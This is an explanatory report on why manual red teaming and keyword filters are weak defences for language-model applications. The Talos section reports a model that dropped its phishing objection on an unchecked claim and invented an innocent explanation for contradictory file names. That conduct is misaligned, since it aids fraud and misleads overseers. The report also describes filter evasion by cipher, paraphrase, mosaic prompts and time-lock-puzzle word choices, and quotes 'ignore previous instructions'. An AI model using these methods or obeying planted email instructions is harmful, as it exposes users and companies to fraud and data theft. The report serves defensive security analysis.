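# Limits of manual red teaming and keyword filters as security defences for language model applications

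## Language model applications, their attackers, and two common defences

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language model application is a product built on a language model, such as a customer service chatbot, a search assistant, or a tool that sorts job applications. The developer writes instructions for the model, connects it to data sources, and often gives it tools for tasks such as sending emails or changing a database. People attack these applications for much the same reasons they attack other software. They want to steal data, commit fraud, or get a service to do something its owner forbids.

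Many teams defend their application by blocking any text that contains a word or phrase from a forbidden list, and by asking a few people to try to break the product before launch. Both practices are inexpensive and catch some attacks, but a team learns little from either about what a determined attacker could do.

In an invented but typical example, a company runs an email assistant that reads an employee's mailbox, drafts replies for the employee to send, and enters invoices into the accounts system without asking anyone. The developers wrote a list of 200 banned phrases, and their software blocks any incoming email or typed request that contains one. Staff then spent two days trying to make the assistant misbehave, and the company launched it after all 60 attempts failed.

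### One stream of text

The model inside this assistant receives the developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, followed by the employee's request, and then the emails and invoices that the software fetches, along with whatever the tools return. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that agents follow to work through a task in steps. At each step the model produces some text and, if it needs to, a request to use a tool. The tool's output is added to the earlier text, and the model uses all of it to take the next step. The cycle ends when the model requests no more tools. *PIPETTE* treats the system prompt and the user's task as trusted and everything the tools bring back as untrusted, because outsiders may have written it. For example, anyone who knows the employee's address can put text into the mailbox.

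The software joins all of this into a single sequence before the model processes any of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a harmless example in which the system prompt asks for answers in the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A small piece of code called the chat template puts a marker and a role name ("system" or "user") before each message and a closing marker after it. At the end it adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which cues the model to start writing. The result is a sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The markers are tokens too, and only they separate the pirate instruction from the user's question.

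The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, traces many security weaknesses of language model applications to this shared channel. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The comparison is fair about the cause, but David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that it misleads people about the defence. Database programmers can use parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C expects that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

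Developers have tried to train models to make the separation that the format lacks. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the sources of instructions from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source. OpenAI further trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts of this kind. Its score on TensorTrust, a benchmark of attacks on a model's instructions, rose from 0.76 to 0.91 for users working against a developer. The gain is large, but the training only makes mistakes less frequent, whereas a parameterised query rules them out.

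Part of the trouble seems to be that models respond more to how a text sounds than to the role marker around it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role it has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers. They then removed the markers from a short conversation about gardening and wrapped all of it as user text. The passages in the style of a model's private reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. This result comes from one conversation and one open-weight model, though they found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion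 to 70% where they found the most.

A more drastic remedy is to change the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes applying a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent each data token, so that the network represents instructions and data differently from the first layer onwards. The method works only if the software can identify in advance which text is data. An email assistant can do this for incoming emails, but a general chatbot often can't, because its users paste instructions and documents into the same box.

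### Who attacks, and who bears the harm

The single stream allows three kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do what its developer forbids. In a direct prompt injection, the user supplies text that overrides the application's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, that text arrives in an email, a web page or the output of a tool.

| Attack | Attacker | Route | Who usually bears the harm |
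| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own messages | Other people, if the forbidden output helps to hurt them, and the developer whose rules fail |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user's own messages | The company running the application, through leaked instructions or misuse of its tools |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | Emails, web pages, documents, tool output | The user and the user's employer |

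The first two rows overlap, since a user may override the system prompt to get forbidden output. People also mix up the names. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained of repeatedly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking.

The confusion matters because the third row describes a different kind of attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection when most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. It showed that an attacker could remotely affect other people's systems by planting text where an application was likely to fetch it, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on the researchers' own test applications. Text on a web page could influence the model even when it was invisible to the person reading the page. The paper also listed email as a route, including the possibility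 of a message that makes an assistant forward copies of the message to others. David C gives the more everyday example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection as outside content gaining influence over a system although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. This definition helps with less obvious cases. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which a user copies a passage from a website and pastes it into a chatbot, unaware that it contains an attacker's instructions. This still fits the definition, even though the user pasted the text, because the attacker who wrote the instructions has no authority to direct the system.

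Jailbreaks and indirect injections also call for different responses. A model can refuse a jailbreak because the request itself is the problem. He and colleagues point out that refusal is a poor answer to an indirect injection, where the user has asked for something harmless and still needs it done. If a supplier's email contains both a genuine invoice and a planted instruction, refusing would stop the attack but leave the invoice unfiled, so the assistant should file the invoice and ignore the instruction.

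### Where a filter can sit

A keyword filter is a rule that blocks or flags text containing listed words, phrases or character patterns. It can check input before the model processes it and output before anyone receives it. It can also check tool calls, which are actions the model requests, before the software carries them out. For example, it might check the address on an outgoing email or the payee on an invoice.

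Filters address different risks depending on where they run. An input filter can block a known attack before it reaches the model, but it has to classify the text before the model has responded. An output filter checks the response itself. NIST describes providers who guard against theft of the system prompt by checking responses for a distinctive word or phrase from it, but adds that nobody has yet shown such defences to be rigorous. A filter on tool calls runs last, checking the actions the model requests before the application carries them out.

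Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that some systems also did not apply their input filters to material the model retrieved, which left the indirect route open. The invented company's list does cover incoming email, but the company does not check the model's output or tool calls, so an email that passes the 200-phrase filter faces no further check before the model acts on the accounts system.

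Some teams replace or supplement the list with a learned detector, a classifier trained to score text as safe or unsafe. Filters and detectors both block some harmless inputs, and the share of harmless inputs they block is called the false positive rate.

### Playing the attacker

Red teaming means testing a system by playing the attacker. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces its main ideas back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious disputes, and its name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States.

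Computer security quickly adopted the idea. According to The CyberWire, a study by Willis Ware and others showed how spies could penetrate computers and copy their files, and it led government scientists to spend more than a decade quietly trying to break into sensitive machines, which they managed every time. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run similar "tiger teams". NIST still defines a red team along military lines, as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems (WTOP, 2026).

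The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) presents a US Navy programme as an example of military red teaming done well. Since the early 1970s, the programme had looked for ways an enemy might find and threaten the country's missile submarines. It had steady funding, highly competent people, access to the details of what it was testing, and a direct line to a senior official who could act on the findings. The report calls the Pentagon's overall record "mixed at best". Members of the board's task force said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams.

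That complaint also applies to AI. Feffer and colleagues found so little agreement about what red teaming involves that they asked whether it was "the stuff of vibes". It is useful to distinguish red teaming in general from informal red teaming, which has no stated threat model, success criterion, coverage record or repeatable procedure. The two-day test of the email assistant lacked all four. Nobody recorded which attacker the staff were playing, what would count as a success, or how many of the 60 attempts came in as emails from outside and how many the staff typed themselves.

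A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, what they can access and what they know. In the one He and colleagues use for their agents, the attacker wants the agent to carry out a task the attacker has chosen. The attacker can change some of the data that the tools return, but not the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights. The attacker also knows how the defence works and may query the agent repeatedly. The assumption about knowledge is an old one in security. *Keep telling yourself*, from the US national laboratory Sandia, reports that the lab's computer red team assumed its opponents could learn how a system was designed.

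Once testers have a threat model, they can measure attack success rate and coverage. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal within a stated number of attempts per case. Coverage is how much of the space of entry points, attacker goals and distinct techniques the test has exercised. Testers may use a static attack set, which is a fixed collection of attack texts written before the defence under test existed, or an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, observes its responses and revises the attack. He et al. warn that machine learning researchers tend to use "adaptive" to mean that the attacker knows the defence, while security researchers tend to use it to mean that the attacker revises the attack. In this report, it means both.

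### Assurance, and how it becomes false

Assurance is a claim about a system's security, together with the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. For the email assistant, the claim might be that no outsider can get a fraudulent invoice into the accounts system by sending an email. The evidence would be a test of that specific claim. The conditions would include the version of the model, the list of phrases, the tools the assistant can use, and the skill, time and knowledge of the attackers it faced.

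People who hear that an application was red-teamed seldom hear the conditions on that result. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that it may miss what attackers with more time, resources or luck would find. A new attack technique or an improvement in the model's abilities can invalidate the result. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) observe in *STAR*, a paper from Google, that AI developers use red teaming to reassure decision-makers and the public, although the field has no consensus on best practice. Feffer and colleagues are more critical, concluding that red teaming in public debate does more to soothe regulators than to solve the problem, though they accept that companies may use it effectively in private.

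False assurance is confidence in a claim that goes further than the evidence, or whose conditions no longer hold. Even if the email assistant would in fact resist every attack anyone ever sends it, the company's confidence would still be false assurance, because the test gave the company no good reason to believe this. The 60 failed attempts show only that these members of staff, using these messages over two days, did not get past this version of the assistant. The company launched on the belief that the assistant could safely run unsupervised on a mailbox that any stranger can write to.

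## How keyword filters work and why attacks pass them

The protection that the email assistant's 200 phrases give depends on how the filter classifies an email and how much an attacker can change the email without losing its effect on the model.

### From raw text to a decision

A keyword filter first normalises the text, rewriting it in a standard form so that trivial differences don't hide a match. It then compares the result with its list of keywords and acts on any match.

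A keyword filter has to normalise text because programs compare character codes, which differ between "Ignore" and "ignore". The simplest normalisation steps are harmless, but more aggressive ones damage ordinary text.

| Difference in the text | Repair | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital letters, extra spaces, line breaks | Convert to lower case and reduce each gap to one space | Almost none |
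| Wide or decorative versions of letters | Convert each to the plain letter | Some meaning goes too: the same standard conversion turns 10² into 102 |
| Invisible characters between letters | Delete them | Persian and several Indian scripts need some of them for correct spelling |
| Letters from another alphabet that look Latin | Replace each with its Latin twin | Genuine Russian or Greek text becomes garbled |
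| Spaces or dots between the letters of a word | Delete all of them | Neighbouring words run together, so "compass wording" now contains "password" |

These repairs undo changes to characters, so they don't help a filter catch a synonym, a new misspelling or a sentence in another language. A filter can also decode common encodings such as base64, which writes data as letters and digits, but only the encodings its developer thought of.

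The matching step can use three kinds of rule. A literal rule looks for an exact phrase. A pattern rule looks for a family of phrases, such as "ignore" followed by up to three other words and then "instructions". A combination rule fires only when several words or phrases occur in the same message, for example "urgent", "bank details" and "new account". Each of these is common in office email, so a rule that fired on any one of them would flag too many harmless messages to be useful.

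When a rule matches, the filter can block the message, mask the matching words and pass on the rest, or pass on the whole message and log the match. Blocking may delay a legitimate message, such as a genuine invoice. Masking leaves the rest of an attack in place. If the filter deletes the phrase instead, the text on either side can join to form the same phrase again, so the filter has to run again on the result. Logging doesn't stop the attack, but it gives the team a record to investigate.

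Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic rules about a text's form, such as a ban on any slur from a given list, from semantic rules about its meaning, such as a ban on instructions for breaking the law. Keyword filters can enforce only syntactic rules, but a team that writes a list of attack phrases nearly always wants to enforce a semantic one, such as "no outsider may give the assistant orders". The list only approximates that rule, and attackers look for wording that breaks the rule without matching anything on the list.

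### One instruction, many wordings

The easiest way past a keyword filter is to reword the attack. For this reason, David C tells developers to be wary of blocking known bad content. A filter may catch "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can rephrase it in infinitely many ways.

The number of possible wordings grows quickly with the length of an instruction. If an instruction has eight words and the attacker has five workable choices for each, the attacker can write it in 5⁸, or 390,625, ways without changing the word order, compared with the 200 entries on the company's list.

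Patterns, combinations and shorter phrases cover more wordings per entry, but they also match more harmless email. A rule that blocks "ignore" followed closely by "previous" will stop a supplier's email that says "please ignore my previous invoice, the total was wrong", which is the kind of email the assistant is meant to handle. Lengthening the entries reduces these false matches but misses more attacks, and no setting of the list avoids both problems.

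### Text the model can decode and the filter cannot

A keyword filter compares characters, whereas a language model can translate, correct misspellings, work out what an indirect description refers to, and follow instructions for decoding a text. Even a very long list of English phrases would therefore miss an instruction in Portuguese, which may affect the model just as the English version would.

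Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an experiment that exploited this gap. Jaiden Fairoze, a researcher at Berkeley, and colleagues disguised forbidden requests with a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another. They told the model how to reverse the cipher and asked it to answer the decoded request. The filters on services including Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could not decode the text, so they passed it on to the models, which decoded it and returned the forbidden information.

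Those services use filters more capable than a word list. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tested two small learned detectors, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and 88% after the researchers shifted each letter three places along the alphabet. ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and 92% in the cipher. These figures measure only whether a prompt passed the filter, and a prompt that passes can still fail to make the model misbehave. Ball and colleagues give only two examples on that question, both with a leading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

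Blocking any input that doesn't look like ordinary language would stop crude ciphers with little effort, but it would also block some order codes and attachments. It would not stop translated or paraphrased attacks, because these are still in ordinary language.

### Attacks made of ordinary words

Some injections need no disguise because they contain nothing that a keyword list could reasonably forbid. Vissers, in *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, describes one that researchers at Blue41, a security company linked to the Belgian university KU Leuven, found in an email assistant. The assistant routed incoming mail by rules that the user had written, such as sending invoices to the finance department. The attacker added a short note to an email thread, asking for the routing rule to follow the thread's tags and supplying tags that described the sender as trusted and the message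 as an invoice. The assistant accepted these tags and rerouted the mail.

Nothing in the note resembles an attack. A colleague could have written it, and it would have been helpful in a company that did tag its mail. It did harm only because this assistant chose its rule by analysing the body of the email, which any sender could write. A filter with no information about the routing system cannot tell the harmful note from the helpful one. Blue41 sells a monitoring product that competes with text filters, so Vissers has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but anyone can compare the note with a list of forbidden phrases and find no match, without relying on the company's statistics.

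OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a longer example, an email attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a staff restructuring, with a friendly greeting and a list of action items, one of which asks for an employee's name and address. Further down, it states that the reader's assistant has authority to submit those details to a compliance system, which is actually an address chosen by the attacker. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and that products which classify inputs as malicious or normal don't usually catch them. A filter would have to recognise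 that the email's claims are false, often without the information needed to check them.

Evidence from criminals' own records supports this. In August 2026 Talos, the threat research group at the network company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs that people left behind while using AI tools for fraud, intrusion and other work. The analysis found no sophisticated encoding. Users usually claimed to have permission, for instance by saying they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, or that the job was part of a security competition or an authorised search for bugs. One group built an attack framework called Hephaestus around neutral verbs, so that its instructions to AI agents avoided openly hostile language.

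In another log, a man running a bulk email operation asked for help contacting tens of millions of addresses. The model at first called his plan close to phishing. He replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, and the model dropped its objection without checking. It also invented an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted his claim.

Talos studied people misusing their own AI tools, which is closer to jailbreaking than to indirect injection, and the protections they defeated were mostly the models' own refusals. It gives no success rates, its logs come only from people careless enough to leave them behind, and some models refused firmly. The finding is still relevant to choosing what a keyword filter should block. Claims of ownership and permission are among the most common sentences in business correspondence, so a filter that blocked them would also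 block legitimate messages. These attackers also seldom needed a cipher like those used in the experiments.

### A field measurement of five chat services

Most studies of filters use laboratory test systems. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., NDSS security conference, February 2026) measured filters that companies were running for the public. These filters were for political censorship rather than stopping attacks, but they work in a similar way, and the companies have strong reasons to make them effective. Chinese law requires the companies to keep forbidden content out of their services, and authorities have ordered some AI services to close for operating without meeting legal requirements.

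The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen all 240 versions, five times each. A script typed every question into a fresh chat, as a person would, and recorded what appeared on the screen. They also decrypted the traffic between the browser and each company's server to compare what the company sent with what the user saw.

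Doubao blocked 14 of the 240 questions at least once and Baidu-Chat blocked 186, although the same regulators oversee both services.

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question before the model answered it, the service did so in all five runs. The fifth service, Baidu-Chat, almost never blocked at that point and usually acted later. The services blocked output much less consistently. Counting each service separately, they blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but to only 29 of those in all five runs. This is probably because an input filter checks the same question every time, while the model writes a new answer in each run, which may or may not include a forbidden term. Answers to "Who is the leader of China?" reliably included Xi Jinping's name, and DeepSeek blocked them in at least four of five runs in every language.

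Qwen's blocking also depended on the language of the question. It blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty when the researchers asked them in English, but answered both more than half the time when they asked in Chinese. A rule based on a question's meaning should have treated all the versions alike.

Ablove and colleagues found signs that the services used keyword matching to block input. Every question that a service blocked on input contained at least one keyword or combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself. Earlier research had found similar combination rules on the messaging service WeChat. The use of keyword matching is inferred, because the companies don't publish their rules, and a learned detector that weighted certain names heavily could behave similarly. The researchers got past the input and output filters for every blocked question by changing the characters,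 the words or the instructions to the model.

Blocked text also reached the user's machine. The services send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it, and the output filter checks the pieces as they accumulate. By the time the filter blocked an answer, DeepSeek and Qwen had on average sent nearly a full-length answer, which the browser then removed from the screen. Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer and hid most of it. When a service blocked a question after searching the web, it had already sent the search results, which for Kimi averaged 27 links per question. Anyone who inspected the traffic could read all of this. A company can prevent this by holding back the answer until the filter has checked all of it, but the user then has to wait longer to see any text.

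The measurements cover one week in March 2025, and all five services have changed since. The researchers also picked questions likely to trigger censorship, so the totals don't show how often ordinary users encounter blocks.

### Limits in principle

Learned detectors are meant to avoid these failures by filtering for meaning instead of specific words. Two groups of theorists have argued that even this approach has limits that better engineering can't remove.

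Glukhov and colleagues begin with the code that people ask language models to write, which a provider may want to block if it behaves like a virus. In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem showing that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. A filter that always recognised malicious programs would be such an algorithm, so nobody can build one. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

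The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly cover real computers, which have finite memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem remains hard in practice. The theorem rules out only a filter that never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A filter could still be safe by blocking every program that it can't verify. This would cause little inconvenience for an assistant that files invoices, because suppliers rarely need to email it a program.

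Their next argument does apply to texts of limited length. An encrypted copy of a forbidden text should also be forbidden if the recipient can decrypt it. But any permitted text could be the encrypted form of a forbidden one under some code. A filter with no information about which codes the user has must therefore permit everything or nothing. The user can get a forbidden text even if the filter allows the model only two replies, "yes" and "no". The user asks for the first binary digit of the text, with "yes" standing for 1 and "no" for 0, then opens a new chat and asks for the second digit, and so on until the text is complete.

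This works only if the model can apply whatever code the user describes and the input filter lets the description through. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues thought GPT-4 would struggle with the yes-and-no version. Today's models, which can run programs as they work, are much closer to being able to apply any code a user describes. The attacker must also receive the replies, as a user attempting a jailbreak always does. An outsider who plants text in an email receives them only if the assistant has some way to send them.

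The same paper describes "mosaic prompts", in which an attacker collects harmless pieces and assembles them into something forbidden. Its example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for their return. Each function in such a program can be harmless on its own, so a user can request the functions in separate chats and combine them later. A filter that checks one text at a time never receives the whole program. However, the attacker needs to know how the pieces fit together, which limits the damage.

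Unlike the argument from undecidability, this one is based on what criminals do. Talos found users splitting risky jobs across sessions and files. The Hephaestus framework divided its attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the full objective, and Talos found little or no sign that any model objected. An email assistant is vulnerable to a similar attack. One message might mention that a supplier has changed banks, and an ordinary invoice might follow a week later. Neither is suspicious alone, but the assistant could combine them and pay the wrong account.

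The other group, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), took a cryptographic approach in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, the preprint of the work that includes the cipher measurements. A filter usually has far less computing power than the model it protects, and they constructed prompts that exploit this difference.

Their construction relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. The answer is r^(2^t) mod n. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. Cryptographers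 believe that when the primes are very large, nobody can find this shortcut without knowing them, and that using many computers at once doesn't help.

The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that only the solution to the puzzle decrypts it. The result looks like a string of random digits, which the attacker hides in the choice of words. For example, if innocent emails begin with "Hello" half the time and "Hi" the other half, an attacker can send one binary digit by writing "Hello" for 0 and "Hi" for 1, and the email looks like any other. With enough word choices, the attacker can send the whole puzzle and the encrypted instruction. A model that knows the scheme recovers the digits from the words, does the squarings, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter that lacks the time to do the squarings can't distinguish the digits from random ones, so it can't tell the harmful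 email from an innocent one.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some attacker for which every filter much faster than the model fails in this way. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers accept, and that the filter has no access to the model's weights. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct for the proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In the 2026 version, they add that a regulator might require one filter for every company's model, in which case a single model that defeats the filter is enough to show that it is inadequate. A companion theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model, but its proof also relies on a measure of harm constructed for the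 purpose.

The Quanta Magazine headline that AI protections "will always have holes" therefore goes somewhat further than the theorem. An ordinary email assistant does not search a supplier's greeting for hidden digits and then perform millions of squarings. The theorem about inputs also does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, although such a filter would roughly double the computation for each request. The imbalance in computing power between filter and model still matters in practice, and the cipher experiments show that attackers can exploit it with just a letter code. The imbalance is about as large as it can be for a phrase list, which does almost no computation.

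### What a word list does well

Keyword filters are still useful. They need almost no compute, finish in a fraction of a millisecond, and always give the same result for the same text. When a filter blocks something, a developer can identify the entry responsible and correct it. Anyone can check whether a pattern occurs in a text, which is not fully possible for a judgement about meaning. *Position* (Glukhov et al., 2024), a later version of the same argument, proposes syntactic filtering as a route to methods that provide guarantees. Filters are also much quicker to change than models, so when a new jailbreak starts to circulate, a company can block the known text the same day instead of retraining.

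Keyword filters work best when the team can list or exactly describe every string that matters, as with passwords and access keys. Identifiers for long-term access keys to Amazon's cloud service begin with AKIA, and Talos found a criminal operation searching stolen files for strings of that form. A company can run the same search on text before it leaves its own systems. Payment card numbers have a known range of lengths and a final digit calculated from the others, so a filter can rule out about nine in ten random numbers of the right length without raising an alert.

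A team that checks replies for its system prompt can plant a long random marker in the prompt, which gives the filter a fixed string to search for. If the marker appears in a reply, the prompt has almost certainly leaked. The prompt can still leak undetected in translation, or with the marker spelled backwards, because codes can hide secrets from a filter as well as forbidden topics.

Exact matching works best when the attack requires a specific string. A fraudster's email can describe a bank account in any language or cipher, but the invoice record must eventually contain the real account number for the payment to reach it. A check that compares this number with approved suppliers' account numbers doesn't depend on how the email was worded.

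The company's 200 phrases, by contrast, are meant to cover everything a stranger might write to influence the assistant, which is an open set, and the filter looks for them in the email, where the attacker controls every word. It will still stop attacks that people copy unchanged from the internet, and it costs so little that it may be worth keeping for that. It would probably be more useful for detecting attacks than for blocking them. David C notes that an attacker will likely have to refine an attack before it works, so early failures can warn the defenders. If the filter logged matches for a person to review instead of blocking the emails, a clumsy first attempt would alert the company, and the supplier who wrote "please ignore my previous invoice" would still get paid.

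## Learned detectors and the cost of false alarms

Teams that give up on a phrase list usually replace it with a learned detector. They collect harmless texts and known attacks, label each one, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They hope the classifier will also recognise attacks in wording that nobody has listed.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained a detector of the same name on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 prompt injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. These datasets contained few attacks inside emails, tables or web pages, so they had a language model write more. The detector is much smaller than a chatbot's language model and takes about 15 milliseconds to check a text.

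Like a keyword filter, a detector can run before or after the model. It gives each text a score, typically between 0 and 1, which is higher the more closely the text resembles the attacks in the detector's training data. The team chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and the software blocks anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text, and raising it does the opposite. The team needs a better detector to catch more attacks while blocking less harmless text.

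### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. The detector raises 90 true alarms, plus 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 harmless messages. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

If a share p of messages are attacks, the detector catches a share D of them, and its false positive rate is F, then the share of alarms that are real is pD / (pD + (1 − p)F). When p is very small, F matters far more than D. The next table uses invented rates to show how the results for the same million messages might change as the team raises the threshold. Real detectors show the same pattern.

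| Threshold | Attacks caught | False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99 of 100 | 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 90 of 100 | 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 60 of 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Very high | 20 of 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 16.7% |

For half its alarms to be real, a detector that still caught 90 attacks could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 11,000.

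Whether this is tolerable depends on the volume of messages and on what happens after an alarm. If the email assistant handles 500 messages a day with the same proportion of attacks, the medium threshold produces about five false alarms a day and one real attack every 20 days. An employee could check five emails a day, but might read less carefully after a hundred harmless ones. A service with a million messages a day would need a large staff to do the same, so it would probably block flagged messages automatically, including 9,999 harmless ones a day.

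Accuracy, the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly, hides this problem. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the million messages. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) gives an example from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant. The full attack succeeded in 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second, so a program that always predicted failure would have been more than 99% accurate.

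### Moving the threshold on a real detector

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents' tools return, including PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard). On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the injections at its default threshold but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until only 1% of harmless outputs were flagged, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections.

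At the same false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on another benchmark, BIPIA. The difference probably comes from its training data, which included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's test were not among them, but they came from the same source and were embedded in the same kinds of emails, tables and code. A team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score could therefore find that it catches far fewer injections in practice.

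Summary scores can also mislead because a detector can get better at ranking attacks above harmless texts while getting worse at deciding what to block when false alarms must be rare. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes these two abilities. In one of Liu's results, giving a detector called Sheltron the user's request as well as the tool output raised the chance that it scored a random attack above a random harmless text from 86% to 91%, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the fall may be weak evidence against giving detectors the user's request.

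### Detectors that react to trigger words

A classifier can do well in training by learning that words such as "ignore" are common in attacks, but it then behaves much like a keyword filter. Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of injections than in a collection of harmless prompts. A language model and three human reviewers then removed words with no real connection to attacks. The language model used the remaining 113 words to write 339 harmless sentences, split equally between those with one, two and three trigger words. The researchers checked that every sentence was harmless, so any alarm on NotInject is false.

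| Detector | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Other harmless text wrongly flagged | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge each text | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |

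ProtectAI v2 shows the clearest evidence of a trigger-word problem. It flagged harmless sentences about three times as often when they contained trigger words. When Li and Liu gave it a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, it classified the question as an injection and put very high weight on "ignore". Prompt Guard's result looks worse but is harder to interpret, because it also flagged most of the other harmless text. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only one NotInject sentence but missed most of the attacks, so a low figure in the first column isn't necessarily good.

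Newer detectors do better on NotInject, though some still react to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%. ShieldGemma flagged none, but it missed most of the plain-text jailbreaks in the tests by Ball and colleagues. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports that a detector for combined images and text similarly flagged 18.35% of harmless inputs containing safety-related wording.

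In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared learned detectors with a set of keyword and pattern rules. One test used 1,472 harmless prompts that resembled attacks, many of them about computer security. The rules wrongly flagged 22.9% of these prompts, while the best detector Shire and Kim trained wrongly flagged 38.3%. The detector was still far more useful overall, because it caught nearly all the attacks in the ordinary test, while the rules caught only 3.5%.

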